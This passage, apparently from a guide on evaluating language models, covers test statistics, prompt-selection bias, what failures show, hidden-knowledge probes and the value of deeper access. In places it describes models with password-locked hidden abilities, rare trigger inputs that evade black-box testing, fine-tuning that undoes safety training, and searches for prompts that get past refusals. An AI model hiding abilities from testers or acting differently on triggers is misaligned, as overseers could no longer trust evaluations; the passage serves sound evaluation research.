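where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For the word problems, ρ was about 0.74, so ten versions per template multiply the variance by 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. Software bugs from the same project are much less alike. Qiu found that 40 bugs from just two projects were worth about 26 drawn at random.

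A tester can correct the interval by treating each group as a single unit. If the groups are equal in size, for example, the tester can average the scores within each group and compute the standard error from those averages. This works badly with few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals from ten templates still contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. Asking one question about each of 100 contracts is therefore better than asking ten questions about each of ten contracts. In the multiplication test, a pair and the same pair in reverse order belong to one group.

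### How seeds and settings reorder rankings

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on three sets of mathematics problems, 20 times each, changing only the sampler's random seed between runs. On AIME'24, which has 30 problems, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can move a model past several other models.

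Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. A model called S1.1-7B scored 22.2 percent with one testing program and 17.7 percent with another, while a second model scored 26.6 percent with both.

Many published rankings did not hold up when the models were tested over repeated runs. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent over their starting model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, the starting model averaged 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and Open-RS2 averaged 31.3 percent with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If both models' scores are roughly normally distributed, the starting model would score higher in nearly 40 percent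 of single-run comparisons.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. An API user can send every item ten times, whether or not the API accepts a seed. These repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues also advise choosing the best temperature for each model before comparing models, which is fair if the tester chooses it using development items.

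### Reporting the best of many prompts

Picking the best of many prompts and reporting its score on the same items used to pick it inflates the score, even if every prompt is equally good. If the prompts' scores vary independently, the reported score is expected to be too high by about 0.85 standard errors for the best of three prompts, 1.9 for the best of 20 and 2.2 for the best of 50.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this effect by using two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on the items used to pick it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points higher, on average, than a reference that kept selection and scoring separate. Part of that gap arises because the reference used a weighted mix of prompts rather than the single best one. The error was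 still large enough to change decisions. After a random search on the mathematics questions, the inflated scores and the reference agreed in only 21 of 44 cases on whether the search had beaten the default prompt.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most published scores were above the median score across the prompts it tried. This can happen without cheating, because a developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

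Held-out items solve the problem if the tester runs only the chosen configuration on them. To claim that particular prompts beat the default, the tester needs a stricter threshold. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by 20, so that each comparison has to reach 0.25 percent, and this keeps the overall rate below 5 percent.

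### The result of the multiplication test

In the invented multiplication example, the model got 31 of the 100 held-out products right. The Wilson interval is

(0.31 + 0.0192 ± 1.96 × √(0.002139 + 0.000096)) / 1.0384

which runs from 23 to 41 percent. The result is far below both the claimed 90 percent and the cut-off of 85 correct answers.

A score closer to the cut-offs would have needed more care. A model with a true rate of exactly 90 percent gets fewer than 85 right about 4 percent of the time and 95 or more about 6 percent of the time, so the cut-offs rarely lead to a wrong conclusion about it. But a model with a true rate of 85 percent would fall below the lower cut-off only 43 percent of the time. A score of 88 would have left the claim open, with an interval from 80 to 93 percent, and distinguishing a true rate of 88 percent from 90 would take nearly 2,000 items. A tester who runs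 more items should choose the number in advance, because adding a few at a time until the interval excludes 90 percent makes a false conclusion more likely.

The same configuration had scored 34 percent on the 200 development pairs. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 5.7 points, so the 3-point drop is not evidence that the tester had overfitted the prompt to the development items.

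To measure how much the better prompt helped, the tester could also run the plain instruction on the held-out pairs, making no further changes afterwards. If the plain instruction gets 4 right, and the better prompt also solved 3 of those, then the better prompt wins on 28 pairs and loses on one, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The gain is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.

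The 31 correct products also establish an existence claim. Pass@5 would be the wrong figure to report, though, because a user who needs the product has no way to check the answers. The tester could report the result like this, adding the snapshot, the date and the temperature:

"Without reasoning or tools, and with one reply per item, the model gave the exact product for 31 of 100 random pairs of six-digit numbers (95 percent Wilson interval: 23 to 41 percent). The prompt used commas, worked examples and reversed digits. The plain instruction scored 4 percent on the same 100 pairs. After trying six changes, we chose the prompt on 200 separate pairs, where it scored 34 percent. The result refutes the claim of 90 percent accuracy for this configuration."

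## What repeated failure does and does not show

A model that gets 31 of 100 six-digit products right can multiply at least some six-digit numbers. A score of zero would be harder to interpret. Gwern Branwen wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

### Why one success can outweigh many failures

A single success shows that a model can do a task, if luck or a leaked answer can't explain it. But a wrong reply shows only that the model failed once in one configuration, and testers can try just a tiny fraction of the alternatives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, and a patient tester might try a thousand.

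Gwern compared testing a language model to giving a child an intelligence test. A child can hardly get a top score by accident, but may easily get a low one because they are afraid of the psychologist or don't speak the language well.

There are a huge number of untried prompts, and they usually differ from the ones tested. A drug trial on a few thousand patients can support conclusions about millions of people as long as the patients resemble them. A tester's prompts are usually variations on one or two ideas, and the prompt that works may be based on a third, such as writing the digits of a product in reverse. For the same reason, a thousand failed replies to one prompt can be weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than ten failures on ten very different prompts.

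### Where the principle goes too far

Taken literally, Gwern's standard that any working prompt counts would make it useless to claim that a model lacks an ability. No number of failed prompts could support such a claim, because there would always be another prompt to try, and a prompt that contained the answer would refute any such claim.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves an extreme version of this: there is a single fixed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt, which works like a computer program. By the "any prompt" standard, this transformer can do everything a computer can, although the skill comes from whoever writes the prompts.

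Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability has to specify which prompts count, such as those that give general help but no part of the answer. If a thorough search finds no such prompt that works, that supports the claim, but finding even one refutes it.

In practice, Gwern was more moderate than the slogan. He blamed most GPT-3 failures on a poor prompt, too little room for text, the way software splits words into tokens, or unlucky sampling, and considered a real inability only after ruling these out. In one test, GPT-3 had to judge parity, meaning whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Its probabilities for the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal, however many examples the prompt contained. This is better evidence of inability than a list of wrong answers, because even a slight ability should have moved the probabilities.

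### One right answer in a thousand

In 2020, Alex Turner published his Hawking interviews in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Readers of the post discussed how often a model has to be right before it "knows" something.

One reader gave GPT-3 a line about a logic lesson in which all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. On the first try, GPT-3 described a blarg as a hairy man with a big nose who likes pink underwear, and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. Several more tries produced nonsense. The reader concluded that GPT-3 was "perfectly capable of sophisticated logic" but acting like a dumb human.

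That conclusion is too strong. The two descriptions fit the logic only loosely, since a big nose has nothing to do with hygiene, and a model that didn't understand the logic could have written them. If we dismiss the nonsense replies because the model was only acting, no result could count against the claim.

Another participant argued that a model that correctly answers "six plus eight" within a few tries must have some understanding, because there is one right answer and endless wrong ones, although a lucky guess is possible with such small numbers. Someone else imagined a model that explains gravity with general relativity a tenth of the time and with Newton's theory otherwise. Such a model seems to need only a little more evidence to settle on relativity. But the participant did not know whether to say that a model understood gravity if it gave relativity a tenth of the time, Newton's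 theory two tenths of the time, and irrelevant text the rest.

If a model gets the product of two six-digit numbers right one time in a thousand, it must be computing something, because blind guessing would almost never succeed. It might, for example, work out nine of the twelve digits and guess the other three. Few people would say that it can multiply six-digit numbers, and a bookkeeper could not pick the right product out of a thousand replies. But a burglar with a list of a thousand combinations that included the right one could open a safe by trying each one. Reporting the success rate avoids the argument over the word "can" and lets readers judge whether the rate is high enough for their purpose.

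### Answers that a model never gives

The LessWrong participants agreed that nobody had defined "knowledge" clearly enough to settle the matter. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that researchers can compute. They collect plausible answers to a question, give each one a score, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge, according to that scoring method, is

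K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 means a perfect ranking.

Gekhman and colleagues compared two ways of scoring answers. "External" methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The three they used were the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their "internal" method uses the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes while processing the question and answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on about 2,000 other questions to predict from the hidden state whether an answer was correct. When the probe ranks answers better than every external method, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

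They tested three small models with public weights (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

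| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability of producing them gets only three pairs right, so K is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

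The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For example, the gap would be 40 percent if the best external method ranked half of the pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70 percent correctly. A 40 percent gap does not mean that 40 percent of the models' knowledge was hidden.

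On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer, yet the probe ranked the correct one above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2 percent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. A tester who saw 1,000 failures could conclude, by the 3/n rule, that the model's success rate with that prompt was probably below 0.3 percent, but not that the network contained no information about the answer.

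### How much knowledge is hidden

Most people mean more by knowledge than a perfect ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe's highest score was 0.465. If that score is read as a probability, even the highest-scoring answer was more likely wrong than right according to the probe.

Luck may also explain some of the 9 percent. Those cases make up about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong. If such a question has only five different wrong answers, ranking them and the correct answer at random puts the correct answer first one time in six. With 50 wrong answers, the chance is one in 51. But luck can't easily explain why the probe did better in all 12 comparisons.

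As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an accurate probe shows that information is present in the network's activity but doesn't show that the model uses it to produce an answer. Because the probe learned from labelled examples, it may also combine pieces of information that the model never combines itself.

Other studies disagree about how much hidden states add. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports Gekhman and colleagues, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. A simple formula fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers. But in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output barely improved the detection of wrong answers. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, rose by between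 0.0016 and 0.0596. The smallest gains came on a task where the other signals were already nearly perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less, which was within the noise.

These two results concern telling right answers from wrong ones across many questions, while Gekhman and colleagues ranked different answers to the same question, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, the two results are a reason not to treat 40 percent as a typical gap for language models.

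The wording of the prompt is the main concern for a tester with API access. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, but they worded each question in only one way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a later study that Gekhman co-wrote, suggests that the right prompt may draw out some knowledge that seems visible only inside a model.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' replies. A fact counted as "encoded" if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counted as "known" only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that asked about it in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

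GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. "Failed to recall" is a strict label, since it applies when a model fails even one of the four questions. A tester who asked only the failed question would still have underestimated what these models could do.

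The study also suggests a test that needs no access to hidden states. Models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at picking the right answer from several options. If a model fails to produce an answer, the tester can therefore offer the answer alongside plausible wrong ones, in random order. Scoring above chance shows that the model has some relevant information, but not that it can produce the answer unaided.

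### What behaviour alone can bound

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine how much anyone can learn from a model's replies.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) assumes that a model is indistinguishable from a safe one except on certain "trigger" inputs, and that these inputs are rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested with hardly any snow and then sold in a snowy region.

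Suppose a model always fails on certain trigger inputs and never fails otherwise, and that triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in real use. Srivastava proves that if a tester draws 1,000 test inputs at random, the estimate of the failure rate in use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for the worst model of this kind, whatever method the tester uses. The tester would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one trigger. The same reasoning applies to an ability that appears only with rare prompts.

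The guarantee is much weaker when testers choose each input based on earlier replies. With the same numbers, Srivastava proves a minimum error of only about 0.002 percentage points. To show that such testers can miss a large danger, he has to assume that the trigger depends on a secret they lack, such as a cryptographic key. His results describe the worst possible model and don't show how often real models are like this.

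In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) assumes that a model's reply depends only on what it distinguishes in the input, with no memory of earlier tests. A model that can't tell 483,917 from 483,918 will give the same answer when asked to multiply each by the same number, so at least one answer will be wrong. Two correct answers show that the model can tell the numbers apart, but a model that can tell them apart may still answer as if it couldn't. Mahran concludes that good performance sets a minimum on what a model can distinguish, while failure sets a maximum only if the model passes whenever it can. Negative results are therefore weaker evidence when a model doesn't cooperate with the test.

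These results concern distinctions between inputs, which are necessary for a skill but not sufficient. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged gives a different output for every different input, but it can't multiply.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the similar but more practical conclusion that behavioural tests can put bounds on what a model does under the conditions tested, but don't measure what it does outside them. Failures can still support conclusions about a wider range of conditions if the tester adds assumptions, and the tester can collect evidence for those assumptions.

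### When failures carry weight

How much a failed search counts depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let s be the chance that the search would have found a working configuration if one existed within the stated range. If the tester starts out thinking that there is an even chance that one exists, the probability after a failed search is

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

A quick search with s = 0.2 lowers the probability from 50 to 44 percent, while a thorough one with s = 0.95 lowers it to about 5 percent.

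Nobody knows s exactly, but testers can roughly estimate it by trying their search on a model known to have the ability. Laboratories call this a positive control. If the search fails there too, its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. The models with a hidden ability in *The Elicitation Game* would be suitable controls. A control can also expose faults in the test items. Running a correct puzzle-solving program on Apple's River Crossing test would have revealed the unsolvable puzzles.

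Varied elicitation raises s more than repetition does. Twelve rewordings of the same instruction may all fail for the same reason, while a change of format, a set of worked examples and a higher token limit address different causes of failure. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that the testers should be at least as skilled as the people whose use of the model matters. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, probably has more people and more skill than the lone attackers it stands in for. If someone later publishes a better scaffold, attackers can use it, so the testers have to repeat the test.

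Skilled testers can still miss the best approach because models may work differently from people. According to Redwood Research, AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A prompt that made the agents work like people could have lowered their results.

Success on easier versions of a task rules out many mundane explanations for failure. If a model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly with the same prompt, it can probably follow the instructions, and the grader accepts its correct answers. A gradual decline in accuracy is more informative. Suppose the model gets 100 percent of two-digit products right, 88 percent at four digits, 31 percent at six, 6 percent at seven and none at eight. This pattern suggests the model is near the limit of what it can do in one pass. A sudden drop from 88 percent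 to zero would be a reason to check for cut-off replies or a change in format, but it would not prove a fault in the test, since small errors can also accumulate quickly in long tasks.

Failures by similar models help too, especially if the models come from different developers and each had its own search for a good prompt. One model's odd reaction to a prompt is then a less likely explanation for the failures. But a broken test would also make all the models fail, so this evidence works best alongside a positive control.

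These signs apply only to the configurations tested. For example, a smooth decline in one-pass multiplication accuracy does not show how well the model would do with a code tool.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

People often state a negative conclusion more broadly than their evidence allows. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity but finds that DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included a scaffold, memory and tools, which staff would use it and for what, or how long the conclusion would hold. The last omission matters because the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

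The table lists negative conclusions from the weakest to the strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It failed in this configuration | The full configuration, the replies and a grader that accepts good answers |
| Its success rate in this configuration is below a stated limit | Enough independent trials on randomly chosen items |
| We found no configuration that works | A varied search, with every attempt reported, and a positive control that succeeded |
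| Probably no configuration in this range works | The same, plus success on easier versions, a gradual decline, failures by similar models, and testers as skilled as the users who matter |
| Current models probably can't do this in this range | The same for the leading models of several developers, with a date |
| It cannot do this | An argument that the task requires something the system lacks |

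The last conclusion sometimes follows from simple arithmetic. A model can't write out a Tower of Hanoi solution longer than its token limit, and no prompt will let it reliably predict tomorrow's coin tosses. For most skills nobody has such an argument, and failed API calls can't replace one, though inspecting the weights may add evidence. Apple's evidence supported a limit on the success rate in particular configurations, but its conclusion about reasoning was much closer to the bottom of the table.

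Suppose a tester extends the multiplication test to eight-digit numbers and the model fails every time. With the snapshot, date and settings added, the report could read:

Without reasoning or tools, the model gave no correct product for 300 random pairs of eight-digit numbers, with one reply per pair. Its success rate in this configuration is probably below 1 percent (95 percent upper limit). We had tried 12 changes to the prompt on separate eight-digit pairs, including worked examples and reversed digits, and none produced a correct answer. With the final prompt, the model correctly multiplied all 100 pairs of two-digit numbers, 31 of 100 six-digit pairs and 6 of 100 seven-digit pairs, so it appears to follow the instructions. Two other developers' models also failed at eight digits after a similar search. These results don't show that no prompt would let this snapshot multiply eight-digit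 numbers in one pass. We can't say how likely our search was to find such a prompt, because we had no model known to succeed at this task. We did not test fine-tuning, reasoning or a code tool.

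## What more can be learned with deeper access than an API

After 300 failures on eight-digit products, a tester with API access knows that the model almost never succeeds with that prompt, but not why. The model may be guessing, it may get most of the digits right, or it may have a skill that the prompt didn't bring out. Deeper access can help tell these cases apart.

| Access | What the tester can do | Doubt about multiplication it could settle |
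|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and count right answers | How often does the model succeed with this prompt? |
| Log-probabilities | See how probable the right answer was | Was the model close, or guessing? |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Train a private version on examples | Does the model have a skill that no prompt brought out? |
| A version without safeguards | Test without filters or trained refusals | Did a safeguard block or change the answers? |
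| Full reasoning text | Read the model's working | If the model may reason, which step goes wrong? |
| Weights and internal activity | Measure what the network computes | Does the network work out the sums that the product requires? |
| Developer's documents | Check training data, tools and internal tests | Did the six-digit successes come from a hidden calculator? |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, group such levels into broader categories. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, to black-box access. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, and allows fine-tuning. They call access to documents, code and training data "outside-the-box". With what they call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights.

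### Log-probabilities

Suppose the model always gets the first three digits and the last digit of a 16-digit product right. If it guesses the other 12, giving each correct digit a probability of 10 percent, it gets the whole product right once in a trillion attempts. If it can partly work out the middle digits and gives each correct one 30 percent, it succeeds about once in 1.9 million attempts. A tester who reads 300 replies will almost certainly see only failures in either case.

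The log-probabilities are very different. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so if each digit is one token, the right product has a log-probability of

12 × ln(0.1) ≈ −27.6

for the guessing model and

12 × ln(0.3) ≈ −14.4

for the better one. A tester with text alone could count the correct digits in each reply, but after the first mistake the model is continuing a number that is already wrong.

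The tester has to supply the correct product and measure the probability the model assigns to it to get these totals. Some APIs report log-probabilities only for the model's own reply, sometimes with a few alternatives for each token. With these APIs, the tester can see how probable the correct digit was at the first mistake if it is among the alternatives, but not what the model would have predicted after it.

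Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, studied how much a tester loses by asking a model for its judgement instead of reading its probabilities. One of their items begins "The archer released the", and the next word is either "arrow" or "interview". The direct method is to compare the model's probabilities for the two words, and the alternative is to ask the model which word is more likely to come next.

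Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models in four experiments, which covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The direct method nearly always did better, with a few exceptions among both the smaller and larger models. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

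Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects that distinction for language models, arguing that the models' behaviour directly reflects their competence and that extra time doesn't help them recover from an error. Hu and Levy point out that models do correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or when they reason first.

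Worked examples might have narrowed the gap, but Hu and Levy's prompts contained none. The models they tested are also old, and they had to leave out GPT-4 because its API didn't provide token probabilities. The direct method can show whether a model assigns a higher probability to "arrow" than to "interview", but not what the model could work out by reasoning for several pages.

By late 2026, the leading models rarely return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, promoted them as a view into the model's choices. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms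 that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. The sample responses in *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, contain no log-probabilities.

A tester can also lose access to logprobs partway through a project. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests that had worked until that day started returning an error.

### Fine-tuning through the provider

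A prompt changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights. For each example, the training software calculates which small adjustments to the weights would make the correct answer more probable, then makes them, so nobody has to guess the right wording. Fine-tuning can also remove a tendency, such as rounding long products, that a prompt would have to counteract on every call.

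In *The Elicitation Game*, a password unlocked the models' hidden abilities, and fine-tuning was the best way to bring out those abilities without the password. Giving the model worked examples or writing the start of its answer also worked fairly well. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model everything it then did, so most of the ability was probably there already.

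*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters in networks that usually have millions or billions. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, rather than bring out an ability it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the kind of training doesn't show which has happened. Good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while training by reward may only make existing behaviour more common. Supervised fine-tuning would also improve a model that already had the skill being trained, although Google Cloud tells customers that it works by teaching the model "a new skill".

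Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more exact measure of how much the model had to learn than the number of training examples. Before each training example, the tester records the model's surprise at the correct answer, s = −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. After training, the tester measures the final model's average surprise on new items. The measure, in bits, is

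EDL = Σ_i (s_i − s_final)

Suppose the model's surprise at an eight-digit product starts at 40 bits, roughly what guessing 12 digits would give, and ends at 1 bit, meaning it gives the right product about half the time. If its surprise falls to 10 bits after one example and to 1 bit after two, the total excess over the final 1 bit is 39 + 9 = 48 bits. If it falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the excess averages 19.5 bits and totals 195,000. The score starts near zero and ends at about the same level in both cases, but the model probably already had the skill in the first case and probably had to learn it in the second.

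*Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an existing ability, a few bits from a single example can often produce a large share of a model's best performance. But there is no natural dividing line between 48 bits and 195,000. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model learning the answer format produces an early drop in surprise unrelated to the skill. The bit total also depends on the training method, and the tester needs the surprise at each step, which a provider may not report.

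A model that fails a task after fine-tuning may still be able to learn it with a different training method. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got less than 1 percent right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100 percent when the training examples included the steps at first and then gradually left them out.

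Few outsiders can now fine-tune the leading closed models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also shut out customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. Google Cloud still sells three kinds of fine-tuning for some Gemini models, including reward-based training that can use as few as several dozen prompts. *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (AWS, 2024) announced fine-tuning for one small Claude model through Amazon. According to the guide *Can You Fine-Tune Claude?* (Lee, 2026), Anthropic's own public API offered no fine-tuning as of April 2026, though large customers could negotiate custom training.

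### Versions without safeguards

A filter that removes payment card numbers from replies might also remove correct products of two eight-digit numbers, which have 15 or 16 digits, about as many as a card number. The tester could mistake this for bad arithmetic. Running the same items with the filter off would show whether the filter was the cause.

The problem is more realistic in security and biology, where OpenAI warns that programs checking GPT-5.6's output for misuse may sometimes block legitimate work. Casper and colleagues note that a tester with black-box access can't study such a filter separately from the model.

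Turning off the filter leaves in place the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. To avoid those, developers can test a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to help with requests but not given the usual training to refuse. Redwood Research describes this as convenient because the same model can be used to test many abilities. A tester without such a version has to find prompts that get around the refusals or train the model to stop refusing.

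Whether to test a model with or without its safeguards depends on the claim. A regulator who wants to know what criminals could do with stolen weights needs results without safeguards, while a test of what an ordinary customer can get from the product today has to leave them on.

### The full reasoning text

If the model is allowed to reason before answering, it can use long multiplication, and a tester who has the full working can check every row. If the addition contains mistakes, the tester could ask the model to check its sums. If the model estimated the product without writing any rows, the tester could try giving it the method.

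Anthropic says that no API setting returns Claude's full reasoning, and that a different model writes the summaries customers can request. A summary may not be enough to find a mistake in the reasoning, because it may leave out the part that contains the mistake. Several recent Claude models may refuse if asked to include their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which a program can send back in a later call but cannot read.

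Even the full text doesn't record everything the network computed. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached those decisions. With arithmetic, we can at least check, because if a row contains a mistake but the final product is right, the model must have corrected the mistake silently or reached the answer some other way.

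Testers also can't examine some claims because providers control whether reasoning can be turned off. Callers can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the one-pass multiplication test can't be run properly on them. Claude sometimes skips reasoning on simple requests, but if a tester kept only those replies, the model's behavior would determine which items were included. GPT-6 Luna accepts requests with reasoning off, as does Claude Haiku 5.5 at most of its effort levels.

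### Weights and internal activity

Bai and colleagues also looked inside their networks to find out why one could multiply and the other couldn't. To compute a digit of a product correctly, a network has to add several single-digit products and the carry from the digits to the right. The researchers trained a probe to read this running sum from each network's internal activity. The probe was much more accurate on the network that could multiply.

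They also changed one digit of the input at a time and measured how the scores for each digit of the answer changed. In the failed network, some input digits had too little influence on the middle digits of the product. That network had learned the digits at either end but never learned most of the middle ones. When the researchers trained a network to predict the running sum as well, it learned to multiply without seeing written working. This is good evidence that the failed network lacked the running sum.

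Such measurements could help explain the 300 failures on eight-digit products. If a probe could read accurate running sums from the model's activity, the model would be doing much of the calculation and failing at a later step, and a search for a better prompt would look more promising. If the probe couldn't, the case that the model can't multiply such numbers would be stronger but not conclusive, because the model might store the sums in a form that a simple probe can't read, or compute them only under a different prompt.

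Bai and colleagues studied a two-layer network trained for one task, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing large models as thoroughly remains an open problem. Changing internal activity directly doesn't always help either. In *The Elicitation Game*, activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's activity while it runs, failed to bring out the hidden abilities.

### Documents

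Access to a model's weights may not settle doubts about its training or the system around it. Bai and colleagues note that closed models that multiply well may be using tools. If the provider described how it runs the model, a tester could tell whether the network or a calculator multiplied two six-digit numbers. Access to the training data would let a tester search it for test items instead of judging from the replies whether the model has seen them.

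The developer's own test results can save an outsider from repeating a failed search, and may include a configuration that worked. Code also helps because, according to Casper and colleagues, developers often spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor without those settings may get a worse result. But the developer may leave things out of the documents it shares, so a tester should still try to reproduce the most important results.

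### Whether an audit needs deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders can't rigorously audit an AI system through its inputs and outputs alone. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their choice can mislead them. They can't examine the parts of the system separately. Their explanations of its decisions are often unreliable, and their results offer little help in fixing the problems they find.

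White-box access provides better ways to search for prompts that get a forbidden answer from a model. Software can use the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make that answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

Casper and colleagues also think that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of balanced replies. The argument depends on the classifier being good enough to find the information if it is there.

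Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, defended black-box audits in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated real people. She agrees that black-box audits don't locate or repair faults, but considers that somebody else's job. An auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, and one who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find them. O'Neil isn't interested in a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination, and she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

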